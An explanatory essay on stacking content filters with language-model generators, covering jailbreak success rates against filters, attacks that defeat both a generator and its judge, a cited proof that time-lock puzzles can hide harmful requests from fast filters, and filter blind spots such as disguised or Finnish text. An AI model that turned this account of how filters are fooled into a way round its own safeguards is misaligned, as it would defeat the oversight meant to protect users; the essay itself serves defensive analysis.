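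A separate filter can catch a jailbreak that works on the generator. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested existing jailbreaks on 417 harmful requests. Three of the attacks got harmful answers from Mistral-7B for 94% to 99% of the requests. Llama Guard flagged 87% to 100% of the same prompts before Mistral answered. When Llama Guard also checked the answers, at most 9% of attempts got past it.

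These figures don't show whether the filter and the generator fail independently. If the generator fails on 98% of prompts and the filter misses 13%, the joint failure rate would be 12.7% under independence and 13% under complete overlap, a difference too small to distinguish the two cases.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. But a filter can meet that standard by flagging everything, and one of theirs, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt. OpenAI's o3 model is better evidence because it caught almost all the attacks while flagging 14% of harmless prompts.

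They also suggest that filters have more trouble detecting the jailbreaks that succeed against the more resistant Llama models. That would be a form of correlated failure, but their main figures support it only weakly. Those figures include attempts that the model refused, and a filter is right to pass a refusal.

Most of these attacks targeted only the generator. An attacker who knows about the filter can do better. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2026), a study by FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, defeated a layered pipeline on 71% of a set of dangerous requests, where an earlier attack had never succeeded. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), a report from the security vendor HiddenLayer, showed that one input can defeat both a generator and an LLM judge of the same kind, but gave no success rate.

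The difference between complying with a request and judging a document probably offers less protection against false documents than against dangerous ones. When a user asks whether zinc improves pregnancy, the generator has no reason to refuse. It repeats a false page because it accepts the claim, and a filter that accepts the same claim will pass the page. Separate patterns for harm and refusal are more likely to help with a page on explosives, because the generator might recognise the danger and answer anyway, while a filter that recognises it could block the page.

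### A proof that some models have no fast filter

A filter can also fail because it is too different from its generator. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
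- The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter cannot fully inspect its internal workings in use.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, and gets 16. Someone who knows only the number 77 has to do the squarings one after another, but someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and subtracting multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, from that exponent doesn't change the final remainder. Dividing 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2⁴ is 16.

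Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings. The proof also assumes that splitting the work among many computers doesn't help. In the construction, a puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt. The attacker can create the puzzle quickly and the model has time to solve it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

Distillation doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem holds even if the developer trains the filter on the model's responses. The filter is limited by the computing time available for each decision.

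Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions of this result. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key, even a filter as slow as the model can fail, because the model has information that the filter lacks. Another theorem, about filters that check answers, shows that for any model there is another model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even if it runs for longer than the model does.

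The theorem proves that such models exist, not that ordinary ones behave this way. The model in the proof is built to solve hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this is contrived, but reply that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes led to real attacks. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but it doesn't show how often a typical filter fails. The main theorem also doesn't rule out monitors that read the model's internal activity, such as those of Bakker and Louizos.

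### The gap in ability

Ordinary filters can have a milder form of the same problem. The filter is usually smaller than the generator, so the generator will be able to interpret some inputs that the filter can't.

Xin and colleagues' results include a likely example. An attack that disguises its requests got harmful answers from GPT-4o 71% of the time. Llama Guard caught 96% of harmful requests in plain language but only 39% of these disguised prompts. The larger o3 caught 97% of them, but in a separate timing test it took about 250 times as long as Llama Guard. Llama Guard may have been trained on too few disguised requests, so the comparison doesn't prove that it lacked the ability to understand them.

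A filter can sometimes block an input without interpreting its meaning. InjecGuard, a classifier that looks for signs of manipulation, flagged all the disguised prompts but only 47% of plain harmful requests. It also flagged 6% of ordinary harmless prompts. Real disguises often look strange, unlike the hidden requests in Ball and colleagues' proof, which look exactly like innocent text.

An evidence filter's gap might be a language it reads poorly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 misleading documents are in Finnish, which the generator reads well but the filter doesn't. The filter passes all 50 because it finds nothing wrong with them. Among the Finnish documents, and among the rest, the two layers fail independently.

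| Documents | Number | Filter passes | Generator would answer wrongly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Other languages | 950 | 50 | 60 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 43 |

The layers fail on the Finnish pages for different reasons, although the overall φ of about 0.37 suggests a shared weakness. The filter can't process the false claim, while the generator can but treats it as true.

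Replacing the generator's labels with expert ones wouldn't help if the new filter couldn't process Finnish either. A filter that was as accurate on Finnish pages as on the others would pass only about three of the 50, and joint failures would fall from 43 to about 5. A larger filter from the generator's own family might therefore protect users better than a small, unrelated one, even if it shared more of the generator's beliefs.

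A developer can test for this gap by prompting the filter's underlying model to summarize the claims in each page the filter missed. If the model can't do this, the filter probably needs to be more capable, or needs a rule that sends pages it can't interpret to a stronger model. If the summary is correct but the filter still passes the page, the filter is more likely misjudging the claims, and better labels may help.
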